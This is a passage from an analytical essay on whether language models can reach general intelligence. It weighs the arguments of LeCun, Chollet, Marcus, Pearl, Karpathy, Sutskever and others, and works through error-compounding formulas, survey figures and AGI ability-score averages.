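P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each token (e = 0.001), the chance that a 1,000-token answer is correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 10,000 tokens it is about 0.005%. LeCun concluded that the chance of a nonsensical answer grows exponentially with length (more exactly, the chance of a good one shrinks exponentially).

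He admitted to Fridman that independence is "a very strong assumption". The assumption that the model never recovers matters at least as much. A programmer who types a wrong line usually finds out when the program fails, and then fixes it. Suppose the model notices and repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do any harm. The rate of damaging errors falls from e to e(1 − r), and the results look very different:

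| Share of errors repaired | Success over 1,000 tokens | Success over 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.005% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

The chance of success still decays exponentially in every row, only more slowly. A reliable test at each stage removes the decay. Suppose the model works in stages of 100 tokens, runs a test that catches every error, and redoes any stage that fails. Each stage passes with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, about 90%, and so needs 1.1 attempts on average. A 10,000-token task then takes about 11,000 tokens. If the model could test only the finished work, it would need about 22,000 complete attempts on average to produce one without a mistake. Good tests for each stage are common in programming and scarce in most other work, so this reply is much stronger for software than for running a company.

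The formula is also consistent with the trend in METR's time horizons. It implies that a model succeeds half the time (P = 1/2) at a length of about 0.69/u tokens, where u is the rate of unrepaired errors, so halving u doubles that length. Even if LeCun's formula is right, horizons can keep doubling as long as the error rate keeps halving, so the argument is incomplete without a further reason why the rate should stop falling.

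LeCun also offers a better argument than the formula. He says developers can train a model to answer the questions most people ask, perhaps 80% of them, but there are vastly more possible prompts than any training can cover. He told Fridman that people had turned good answers into nonsense by swapping a few words of a question into another language. In the formula's terms, he is arguing that the error rate e is small for familiar requests and large for strange ones.

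LeCun also objected that a language model spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question. That is true of each token, but a reasoning model can write many more tokens before answering a harder question. He predicted that planning would require a design extremely different from today's token-by-token models. Reasoning models gained some ability to plan while still predicting one token at a time, which weakens this part of his case. Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* nevertheless lists compounding errors as one of his reasons for starting AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026.

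### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's other main argument compares the amount of data in a model's training text with the amount a child takes in through sight. He has made this calculation at least three times, with very different results. Business Today's *Humans get a lot smarter than that* reproduces his 2023 post about a two-year-old. In the Fridman interview he used a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. In November 2026 the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, reported his latest version, in which the text and the child's vision each come to about 100 terabytes (TB). The figures below are calculated from his own inputs.

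| LeCun's version | Training text | Child's vision | Vision ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 20 TB | 2 years at 20 MB a second ≈ 630 TB | about 32 |
| 2024 | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 20 TB | 4 years at 20 MB a second ≈ 1,150 TB | about 58 |
| 2026 | 20–30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60–90 TB | 4 years at 2 MB a second ≈ 115 TB | 1.3–1.9 |

The Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức uses the lower token count, which gives 60 TB for the text. The arithmetic is correct in each version, but between 2024 and 2026 LeCun cut his estimate of how much data the optic nerve carries by a factor of ten, while the training text grew three- to fourfold. By his 2024 figures, a child takes in about fifty times as much data as a language model. By his current figures, the two amounts are roughly equal, so the amount of data can no longer explain why a child understands the physical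 world better.

The remaining claim is about the kind of data. LeCun thinks people don't write down most of what they learn as babies, because everyone they talk to already knows it. Fridman suggested that language is highly compressed and that a model could work out the physics from a trillion jokes about dropped cups. LeCun disagreed, and counting bytes seems unlikely to settle the matter. Most video frames nearly repeat the one before, so video carries little information per byte. LeCun considers this redundancy an advantage because it gives the learner structure to find.

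People blind from birth grow up with ordinary general intelligence, so vision can't be essential. LeCun can answer that touch has a similar bandwidth, as he told Fridman, but his argument then depends on bodily experience in general. Counting only a child's first four years also leaves out what the child inherits. Mitchell quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience.

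Developers could also just train on video. GPT-4 already accepted images, so LeCun's conclusion that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI doesn't apply directly to the systems now in use. He expects video to need a different method. His group at Meta spent about ten years training networks to predict the missing parts of images and videos, and he calls the results a failure. When a camera pans across a room, nobody can predict the texture of the carpet, and a network that must predict every pixel wastes its effort on such details. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, works in three steps:

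1. One network, the encoder, turns the complete image or video into a list of numbers that summarises it.
2. An encoder, usually the same one, summarises a damaged copy in the same way.
3. A further network predicts the first summary from the second.

JEPA only has to predict the summary, so it can ignore the carpet. AMI Labs is trying to build similar systems that predict the effects of actions.

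If LeCun is right, household robots will need a new method, but it is much less clear that automating legal work or programming will. A model that can't load a dishwasher might still match people across most cognitive tasks, depending on whether physical know-how counts as cognitive. LeCun thinks that abstract common sense depends on physical common sense, and that a model without the physical kind will eventually get abstract questions wrong too. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he accepted in 2026 that language models were becoming really good at writing code, but said "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all".

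### Having a skill and acquiring one

François Chollet, the engineer who co-founded the ARC Prize, objects to the way people measure progress. In 2019 he proposed to define intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, instead of by how many it has. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, adopts this as part of his own definition. Chollet's formula is elaborate, but its core is roughly

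intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system has at the start, including whatever its designers built in. Experience is the practice it gets. The difficulty of generalising is how far the test departs from that practice. Suppose two beginners with equal and negligible priors reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000. The first scores a hundred times higher, even though they now play equally well. AlphaFold would score poorly despite its accuracy, because its designers built in spatial geometry and trained it on a huge archive of similar problems.

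Language models also do poorly by this measure. *The sample efficiency black hole*, a 2026 essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, whereas leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Even 20 trillion tokens would be 100,000 times the person's total. According to the essay, most recent progress has come from more and better data, and models probably haven't become much better at learning from a given amount. Companies hire specialists to demonstrate tasks as specific as turning old documents into polished Word files. Teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and in reinforcement learning a model may attempt a single problem hundreds or thousands of times.

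This criticism, that models need far too much data, is slightly at odds with LeCun's argument that they get too little of the right kind. Both may be right, because a learner with no physical experience might need enormous amounts of text to make up for it.

In a debate with LeCun, reported in 林's *楊立昆再潑LLM冷水*, Adam Brown of DeepMind answered the criticism that language models learn inefficiently by pointing out that AlphaGo did too, and still surpassed every human player. For anyone worried about what AI can do, the skill a system reaches matters more than how efficiently it learned. But AlphaGo could practise by playing itself any number of times, and the rules of Go determined who had won. Brown's reply therefore works well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can generate practice problems and check the answers, but less well for skills where a single practice attempt takes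 a year in the real world.

The other reply is that initial training may be the wrong comparison for a person's education. Once trained, a model can often pick up a new notation or software library from a few pages in its input. If training corresponds to human evolution, the fair test is how fast the trained model learns. Chollet's formula doesn't settle this, because it counts evolved abilities as priors and nobody knows how to quantify them. Unlike a person, though, a model loses what it learns this way when the session ends, unless the software running it saves notes.

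Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to test learning on unfamiliar problems. Models' scores on them have risen sharply, which is some evidence against the claim that models only recall what they have practised. In 2024, before the first reasoning models came out, Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated the remark in October 2026 in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, but Chollet was not judging present systems.

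### Unfamiliar cases and causes

Gary Marcus's central objection, which goes back well before GPT-4, is that a network isn't guaranteed to do well outside its training distribution, the range of situations its training examples cover. A network that has learned from a large sample will usually do well on new cases only if they are of the same sort. According to Bakshi's summary, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in 2019 that recognising statistical patterns isn't enough to recombine familiar ideas as reliably as people do.

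Mitchell describes one way this goes wrong, called shortcut learning. A network learns a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training examples, then fails when the feature is missing. She adds that researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to test, such as "reading comprehension", so a model that has learned a shortcut can appear to have surpassed people at reading.

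Research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, is a good example. Bakshi cites a 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues in which GPT-4 models matched or beat people on most of a set of standard tests. In the same year, Shapira and colleagues found that performance dropped substantially when they reworded the questions or framed them in unfamiliar ways. Bakshi judges the two results compatible, since the first concerns scores on standard questions and the second concerns how well the ability holds up when the questions change. The second result matters more for Marcus's argument.

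Such failures are hard to use as evidence over time, because developers often fix the examples that critics publish, critics then find new ones, and each side counts this in its favour. Tracking the gap between scores on standard and reworded questions across generations of models would be more informative. If the gap closes, Marcus's objection is losing force, but if both scores rise and the gap stays the same, models are answering more questions correctly without becoming more robust. Training on wider data also leaves fewer prompts outside the training distribution, though some will probably always remain, given LeCun's point about the variety of possible prompts.

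Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for work on probability and causation, thinks learning from observation is itself the problem. He bases this on the difference between the probability of Y when we see X happen, P(Y | X), and when we make X happen, P(Y | do(X)). TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl* quotes him as saying that deep learning has produced machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence". The line is from his 2018 book *The Book of Why*, so he wasn't writing about GPT-4.

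If storms come on 20% of all days but on 70% of days when a barometer is low, then P(storm | low) is 0.7. Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather, so P(storm | do(low)) is 0.2, the rate for all days. A program that has only a table of readings and storms can't work out the second probability, however many days the table covers, because the table would look the same if low needles caused storms.

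A language model can get the barometer question right by drawing on what people have already found out, since its training text includes explanations of how barometers work and reports of millions of experiments. Pearl's objection is stronger where nobody has yet worked out the cause, as in much of science, because there a system needs to intervene and see what happens. In its report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), similarly distinguishes passive systems, which typically learn correlations, from robots, which can test causal ideas by acting. It acknowledges that a body isn't strictly necessary for this. A coding agent that changes a line of a program and reruns it is doing a small experiment, so the objection applies more to GPT-4 as released than to current agents. It is still unclear how far experimenting on programs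 carries over to medicine or economics.

All these critics point to something people have and language models lack or have only weakly. Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, takes this approach furthest. He lists 23 requirements for general intelligence and concludes from them that scaling alone can't produce it. He acknowledges that human beings are our only example of general intelligence. People have bodies, learn from little data and remember their lives, but we can't tell from one example which of these traits general intelligence needs.

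### The AAAI survey

Doubts about scaling are common among researchers. A panel of 24 researchers surveyed 475 others for a report it worked on from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the Future of AI Research* (2025). *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

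AAAI reports that 67% of respondents were in universities and 19% in companies. About a fifth of all respondents were students, and 53% lived in North America. Academics may be less swayed by commercial interest, but few of them work on the largest models. The 76% may also be based on fewer people than the full sample, because respondents could choose which topics to answer. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, and 36% answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, that would be about 150 to 170 people, and the 76% would represent about 110 to 130 of them.

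Respondents judged whether scaling "current approaches" would be enough to produce AGI, which is the most ambitious claim people make for GPT-4's successors. Gizmodo's *AI experts say we're on the wrong path to achieving human-like AI* went beyond that question, taking the report to mean that hundreds of researchers think the field is pursuing AGI the wrong way. Respondents were not asked when AGI might arrive, how much of a general system a language model could supply, or whether AI could become dangerous without being general. They also had to interpret "current approaches" for themselves, at a time when reasoning models were only just appearing.

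The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the panel named long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of past events among the missing pieces. Someone who expected developers to add all three to a language model within five years could still have answered "very unlikely", as the firmest sceptics did.

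## The view that language models are general but incomplete

Many people who build language models would accept much of the AAAI panel's list of missing pieces. Unlike LeCun, who wants a different kind of system, they mostly think today's models are a sound base and ask what developers still have to add.

### Memory and learning on the job

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described this position in *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Patel. He compared the transformer to a piece of the brain's cortex, because engineers can train the same design on text, sound or video and it finds the patterns in each. He matched reasoning models to the prefrontal cortex and reinforcement learning to the basal ganglia. But he couldn't think of a counterpart to the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories, or to the amygdala and its emotions and instincts.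 Karpathy wasn't proposing to copy the brain. His practical test was whether anyone would hire a model as an intern, and he thought nobody would, partly because it doesn't remember what people tell it.

A language model keeps what it learned in training in its parameters and the text of the current session in its context. Patel compared the two using Llama 3, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters that learned from 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, the parameters hold

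70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.07 bits per token

While running, the same model stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in its context, roughly 35 million times as much as its parameters store per token of training data. Karpathy therefore calls the knowledge in the parameters a "hazy recollection" and the context a working memory. A model answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in its context.

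However, the context starts empty in each new session, and keeping everything would take a lot of memory. At 320 kilobytes per token, the 200 million tokens a person hears and reads before adulthood would take up 64 terabytes. Developers have found more efficient ways to store and search long contexts, but Karpathy thinks the human brain probably also turns some of the day's experience into lasting changes during sleep. Models have no routine step for reviewing a session, picking out what matters and writing it into the parameters, perhaps into a small extra set for each user.

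It is unclear how much invention this would take. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), covers three existing approaches to memory: further training, longer or compressed contexts, and a separate store that the agent's software manages. Patel suggested that continual learning might emerge by itself if developers rewarded models for doing well over many sessions, much as the ability to learn from examples in a prompt emerged from next-word prediction. Karpathy doubted this. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that continual learning needs an architecture that language models don't have. Bakshi asks whether the current paradigm could supply each thing models lack or whether the gap is structural. Patel, Karpathy and the commenter disagree about which is true of memory.

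Karpathy expected the remaining problems to take about a decade. He described this as an intuition from some 15 years of watching predictions in the field, and Patel said he couldn't tell whether continual learning would take 5 years or 50. Fortune (2025) reported the estimate as a claim that AGI was at least a decade away, but in the interview Karpathy was answering a question about agents that could work like an employee. Such agents would be close to general AI on some definitions and well short of it on others.

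### Poor generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the problem is more fundamental. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He likened them to a student who does well at competitive programming by practising for 10,000 hours and memorising every technique. Most people would expect a student who also did very well after 100 hours to have the better career. Sutskever suspects that developers choose reinforcement learning tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would help explain why a model can score so well on them and still reintroduce a bug it has just fixed.

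Sutskever accepts that evolution gives people a head start in vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But he argues that mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have given us a similar head start, and concludes that people have a better way of learning. The argument is suggestive, but people may do mathematics with abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as judging space and quantity.

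Sutskever discussed one possible improvement, a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. Chess players make a similar judgment when they lose a piece and know at once that they have blundered. The simplest kind of reinforcement learning instead scores a model only after it finishes a problem, so if the answer is right, training reinforces every step, including the wrong turns. But Sutskever said a value function would only speed up learning that could happen without it. He has ideas about the more basic principle that models lack, but declined to describe them.

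If Karpathy is right, developers could add a memory to something like today's models. That might not help much if Sutskever is right, because a model that learns the wrong things from experience would store those in its memory.

Patel is sceptical that AI will soon solve the problem. In his essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover the learning method that people have failed to find for most of a century. He adds that companies are training models in skills as specific as making PowerPoint slides, which suggests to him that they expect models to go on learning badly on the job. The slides are weak evidence, since a company might train that skill because customers will pay for it this year. His doubt about automated researchers is more serious, but much AI research consists of running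 experiments and measuring the results, and a model might contribute a great deal to that without learning as a child does.

The heads of AI companies have also talked about missing ideas. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes OpenAI's chief executive as betting that someone will find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs, an older kind of network for processing text. Marcus calls this a retreat from Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. It may be, but someone can expect a better architecture without thinking that general AI depends on it.

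### The claim that general AI is already here

Other people think language models can be called artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though they are incomplete. The writer Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), says that AGI has arrived and that the important word is "general". In his view, training language models did something new, whereas AlphaGo and AlphaFold were still built for a particular purpose.

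The most prominent version of this claim appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to computer science, concluded that current language models have general intelligence by reasonable standards. According to Johnson's account of the article for the University of California, they look for breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within them). They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, which no person has, or a humanlike way of thinking, because the human brain is only one way to produce intelligence.

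They then consider three levels of evidence:

1. Basic literacy and ordinary conversation, as in a Turing test, where a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text alone.
2. Expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields.
3. Revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

They say the best models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. In 2025, another group at the university found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person.

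Chen and his co-authors, as quoted by Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and its readers, also answer several familiar objections. They argue that a system can be intelligent even if it waits for a task and only answers questions, as the Oracle of Delphi did. They also argue that needing far more data than children do doesn't count against models, because a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. The chess comparison holds for a finished skill, but it doesn't resolve Karpathy's complaint, because an employee has to keep acquiring skills after training ends.

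One reader, the philosopher Tim Maudlin, objected that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. A big enough look-up table, listing a good reply to every possible conversation, would behave perfectly without understanding anything. Such a table is physically impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible sequences of 1,000 tokens, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin knows this, and says his point is only that we should also consider how a system produces its answers. Doing so partly supports the case for language models. Llama 3 has only 0.07 bits of storage per token of its training text, too little to store the text word for word, so it must have found some structure in it. It could still rely on shallow patterns where a person would understand.

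In *AI and the human mind*, a short reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) makes the stronger claim that we need evidence of behaviour that a model's known mechanism, the statistical prediction of tokens, can't explain. This seems too demanding. If neuroscientists eventually explained all human behaviour in terms of neurons, we wouldn't conclude that people had never been intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also doesn't tell us what it computes to predict them.

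Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, rely more on evidence about performance. They accuse Chen's group of redefining AGI, a term earlier researchers had used for robust competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. They say models lack lasting goals and depend on people to set tasks and correct mistakes. They also cite a study that asked people and language models to judge the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently anyway. Chen's group could reply that overconfident people are still intelligent, but the result shows that matching answers can hide an important difference in how people and models handle uncertainty.

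Daniel Story, another Daily Nous reader, noticed that the article first defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, then dismisses the demand for a body as a human-centred bias. If controlling a body is a cognitive task, the definition itself is human-centred. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly criticises the article for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same thing.

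Much of this dispute is about what counts as general intelligence. Sutskever told Patel that "a human being is not an AGI" if the term means a system that already knows how to do everything, because people know relatively little and rely on learning as they go. Chen's group treats human beings as the clearest example of general intelligence. But Sutskever agrees that models beat the average person at language, mathematics and coding, and Chen's group concedes that models need more data. Under the common definition of general AI, the answer depends on whether learning a new job counts as a cognitive task.

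### What still counts as a language model

Some of these arguments may concern systems that developers no longer build. Van Duijn and colleagues summarise today's agents as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model and the harness is the software that runs it. The textbook also uses "LLM" broadly, for any large transformer that handles text, code, images or commands to tools.

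Under that definition, a language model needn't deal only with language, and most of its training may not consist of predicting text. Sutskever had the impression from Twitter posts that companies by then used more computation for reinforcement learning than for the initial training. That is hearsay, but if it is correct, "next-word predictor" is a better description of how such a model produces its output than of how it learned.

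The software around a model can save notes for it when the model itself forgets, so someone testing memory has to decide whether to test the model or the whole agent. The whole agent surely matters most for judging danger or usefulness. When judging whether GPT-4 was on the path to general AI, it also matters whether the model or the software around it does the remembering.

In OpenAI's early years, Karpathy worked on Universe, a project to build agents that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. The agents began with no knowledge of language or the world, pressed keys more or less at random, and rarely earned a reward, so they had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train agents for similar work on top of a language model, with much better results. Far more powerful computers may explain some of the improvement, but the comparison still suggests that much of the agents'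 general ability comes from the language model, as the modest claim about GPT-4's descendants requires.

John Schulman, who helped build ChatGPT, reportedly thinks that conversational ability and general intelligence are different things, and that training for the first needn't produce the second. The source is daily.dev's *ChatGPT co-inventor says chat models were never going to get us to AGI*, a September 2026 summary that doesn't quote him. His reported view counts against tuning models for pleasant conversation as a path to general AI, but not necessarily against agents built on the same models.

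### Does a new idea mean a long wait?

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that even if the sceptics are right and general AI needs a new paradigm, it doesn't follow, as many people assume, that it is far off. He asks how large the new idea has to be. LeCun would keep deep learning and replace the language model, which would require an advance about as important as the transformer. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, and that may require an advance as large as deep learning itself.

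Alexander then uses Lindy's law to estimate the wait for the next advance. The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of going three more years without an equal advance is 9/12, which leaves a 25% chance of getting one in that time. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which makes it sixteen years old, so the chance of an advance equal to it reaches 25% after a little over five years. The table shows the rest of the distribution and adds a row for chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that Alexander dates to 2024.

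| Size of the missing idea | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 years | about 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander emphasises the 25% column because people who expect language models to suffice think general AI will take about three to five years. But the same rule gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized idea will take more than 27 years. The range is so wide because the calculation uses only one fact, the date of the last advance.

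If large advances arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one within s years is 1 − e^(−λs). Alexander lists four in about 70 years: neural networks, the multi-layer perceptron, deep learning and the transformer. That rate gives a 16% chance within three years. Karpathy remembers two or three "seismic shifts" in about 15 years, which gives 33% to 45%. So 25% is a reasonable guess for the next three years, though it depends heavily on what one counts as an advance.

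A new idea as big as the transformer might also not be the one general AI needs. Alexander's list leaves out dead ends because it includes only discoveries that led to today's language models. One of Karpathy's seismic shifts was the move around 2013 to training agents on video games, which occupied much of the field for several years and which he now calls a misstep. Reinforcement learning did become important later, once there were language models to apply it to. If half of transformer-sized ideas supplied what was missing, the 25% chance would fall to about 12%. If general AI needed two separate ideas, each with an independent 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of having both by then would be about 6%.

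Even the right idea takes time to put into use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and the same delay would move Alexander's 25% point from 2029 to 2034. He replies that developers spent most of those five years scaling up, and that the computers they would need now exist. He argues that a laboratory willing to bet on a new method in 2030 could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. Sutskever's recollections partly support Alexander. The image-recognition network that began the deep learning boom in 2012 ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which Sutskever thinks would equal about two of today's.

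Patel objected that people adopted the transformer only after it kept working at larger scales. A company with 50 promising ideas can't tell from small experiments which is the next transformer. Sutskever pointed out that the big companies have committed much of their computing power to serving customers. If the new idea is a way of learning on the job, more chips won't necessarily shorten the months of experience the system needs. Existing computers would probably make the delay shorter than five years, but perhaps not as short as Alexander hopes.

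Alexander also argues, without relying on Lindy's law, that companies have little reason to risk money on alternatives while language models keep improving with scale. If the improvement stops, he expects companies to try proposals that researchers already have, and progress to resume. This assumes that one of those proposals works. Sutskever's account gives some reason for doubt, because he says scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and left the field with more companies than ideas. Alexander expects the rapid growth in the number of AI researchers to speed up discovery, but it will do so less if most of them are working on the same thing.

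## Does skill in one area come with skill in others?

Critics and builders of language models largely agree on which abilities the models lack, but a list of them doesn't show how large the gaps are or whether they are closing. Measuring each ability separately can show this, and it also tests the comparison with AlphaFold, because breadth is the clearest difference between AlphaFold and GPT-4.

A system can be broad because it has many separate skills, or because its skills are connected, so that whatever improves one tends to improve the others. AlphaFold is narrow in both senses. GPT-4 is clearly broad in the first sense. The second is harder to establish but matters more for forecasting, because if skills are connected, progress in programming is evidence about future progress in law or medicine.

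### Ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure breadth. It defines general AI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include both Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, and Marcus. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The list covers ten broad abilities and leaves out physical skills. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as general AI.

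| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability has several parts. Mathematics, for example, has 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. GPT-4 got full marks for arithmetic, half marks for algebra and probability, and none for geometry or calculus, while GPT-5 got full marks for all five. On-the-spot reasoning covers problems that habit and memorised methods can't solve. GPT-5 lost three points in this area, one of them for adaptation. The paper's example of adaptation is a card-sorting task where the player has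 to work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

Of the 30 points in GPT-5's lead, 12 depend on new kinds of input and output rather than better thinking. Ten of these are for vision and hearing, and two are for remembering images and linking them with sounds or words, which count as working memory. Mathematics and reasoning account for another 13 points, which are better evidence of progress towards general AI.

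The marking is also rather coarse. GPT-4 scores zero for vision, although OpenAI had described a version that accepted images. It also scores zero for theory of mind, despite doing well on the standard tests that Strachan's group used. The test specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for developers to train on it. But this leaves much to the marker's judgement, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different markers could give different scores.

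Both models score zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. One sample task is to summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user shared the day before. Developers can partly make up for this by putting everything relevant into the model's context, but Hendrycks and colleagues think this is too expensive and unreliable for work that builds on weeks of experience. They call such workarounds, including web searches that make up for unreliable recall, "capability contortions" and argue that they create a false impression of generality.

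In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish their results listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no 2026 model has an official score yet. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd expects GPT-5.4 to score higher than GPT-5 when it runs inside an agent's software, especially on memory. He is probably right if the tester lets the agent save notes and read them the next day. A tester who regards notes as another contortion might still give it zero on memory.

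AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* uses the profile to examine how large an advance each weak ability needs: routine engineering, a breakthrough the size of the first reasoning models, or a paradigm shift the size of the transformer. Alexander similarly asks how big the missing idea is, but this approach allows a different answer for each ability.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a different list, which also divides general intelligence into ten faculties and draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychology. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in March in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, as Google was launching a public contest to create the tests for it.

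### Which average to use

Adding up the ten scores amounts to taking their arithmetic mean, so excellent mathematics can make up for having no memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a general system needs adequate ability in every area. He uses a family of averages that differ in how heavily they penalise weak spots. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as fractions of full marks, the average is

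M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

When p = 1, M(p) is the arithmetic mean. As p falls towards 0, M(p) approaches the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which is zero if any score is zero. At p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati's coherence score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

The table below shows the results of these formulas for the published profiles. The last column uses Fourati's hypothetical, in which GPT-5's memory storage score rises from zero to 30% and nothing else changes.

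| Type of average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 22% | 54% |

How close GPT-5 is to general AI depends on how we average its ten ability scores. By the arithmetic mean, it is a little over halfway and will get there gradually. By the geometric mean, it has made no progress, but one new idea about memory could take it more than halfway almost overnight, because a modest improvement in memory adds 54 points to the geometric mean and only 3 to the arithmetic mean.

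Fourati himself reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 because his calculation replaces zeros with a tiny positive number so that the formulas still work. The published profile gives about 15% if that minimum is one-millionth of full marks, 31% if it is one-thousandth, and 8% if it is one-billionth, so the 16% mostly reflects an arbitrary choice. His coherence score of 24% depends less on that choice. It differs from the 22% above because of the same substitution and because he used a slightly different total for GPT-5, 58%.

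The arithmetic mean makes sense if most tasks need only one ability, because each extra ability then makes more tasks possible, and the geometric mean makes sense if most tasks need all of them together. Real work is in between. Answering a legal question takes knowledge and reasoning but no lasting memory, whereas looking after a client for a year takes all three.

The strict averages give implausible results for some people. Someone who is deaf would score close to zero for hearing, and someone with severe amnesia would score close to zero for memory storage. Their geometric means would therefore be close to zero, but few people would deny that they have general intelligence. Fourati also applies the strict averages within each ability, which cuts GPT-5's hearing score from about 60% to nearly zero. GPT-5 got full marks for recognising speech but nothing for rhythm, musical judgement or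 distinguishing the sounds within words, which are worth only a point each. It seems wrong for a poor sense of rhythm to cancel out the credit for understanding speech.

Fourati argues that his measure is realistic because its results are close to the models' scores on some hard reasoning tests. For example, GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on one version of Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, which is closer to his figure of 24% than to 58%. But puzzle scores depend on how hard the designers made the puzzles, so this similarity is only weak evidence that his measure is realistic.

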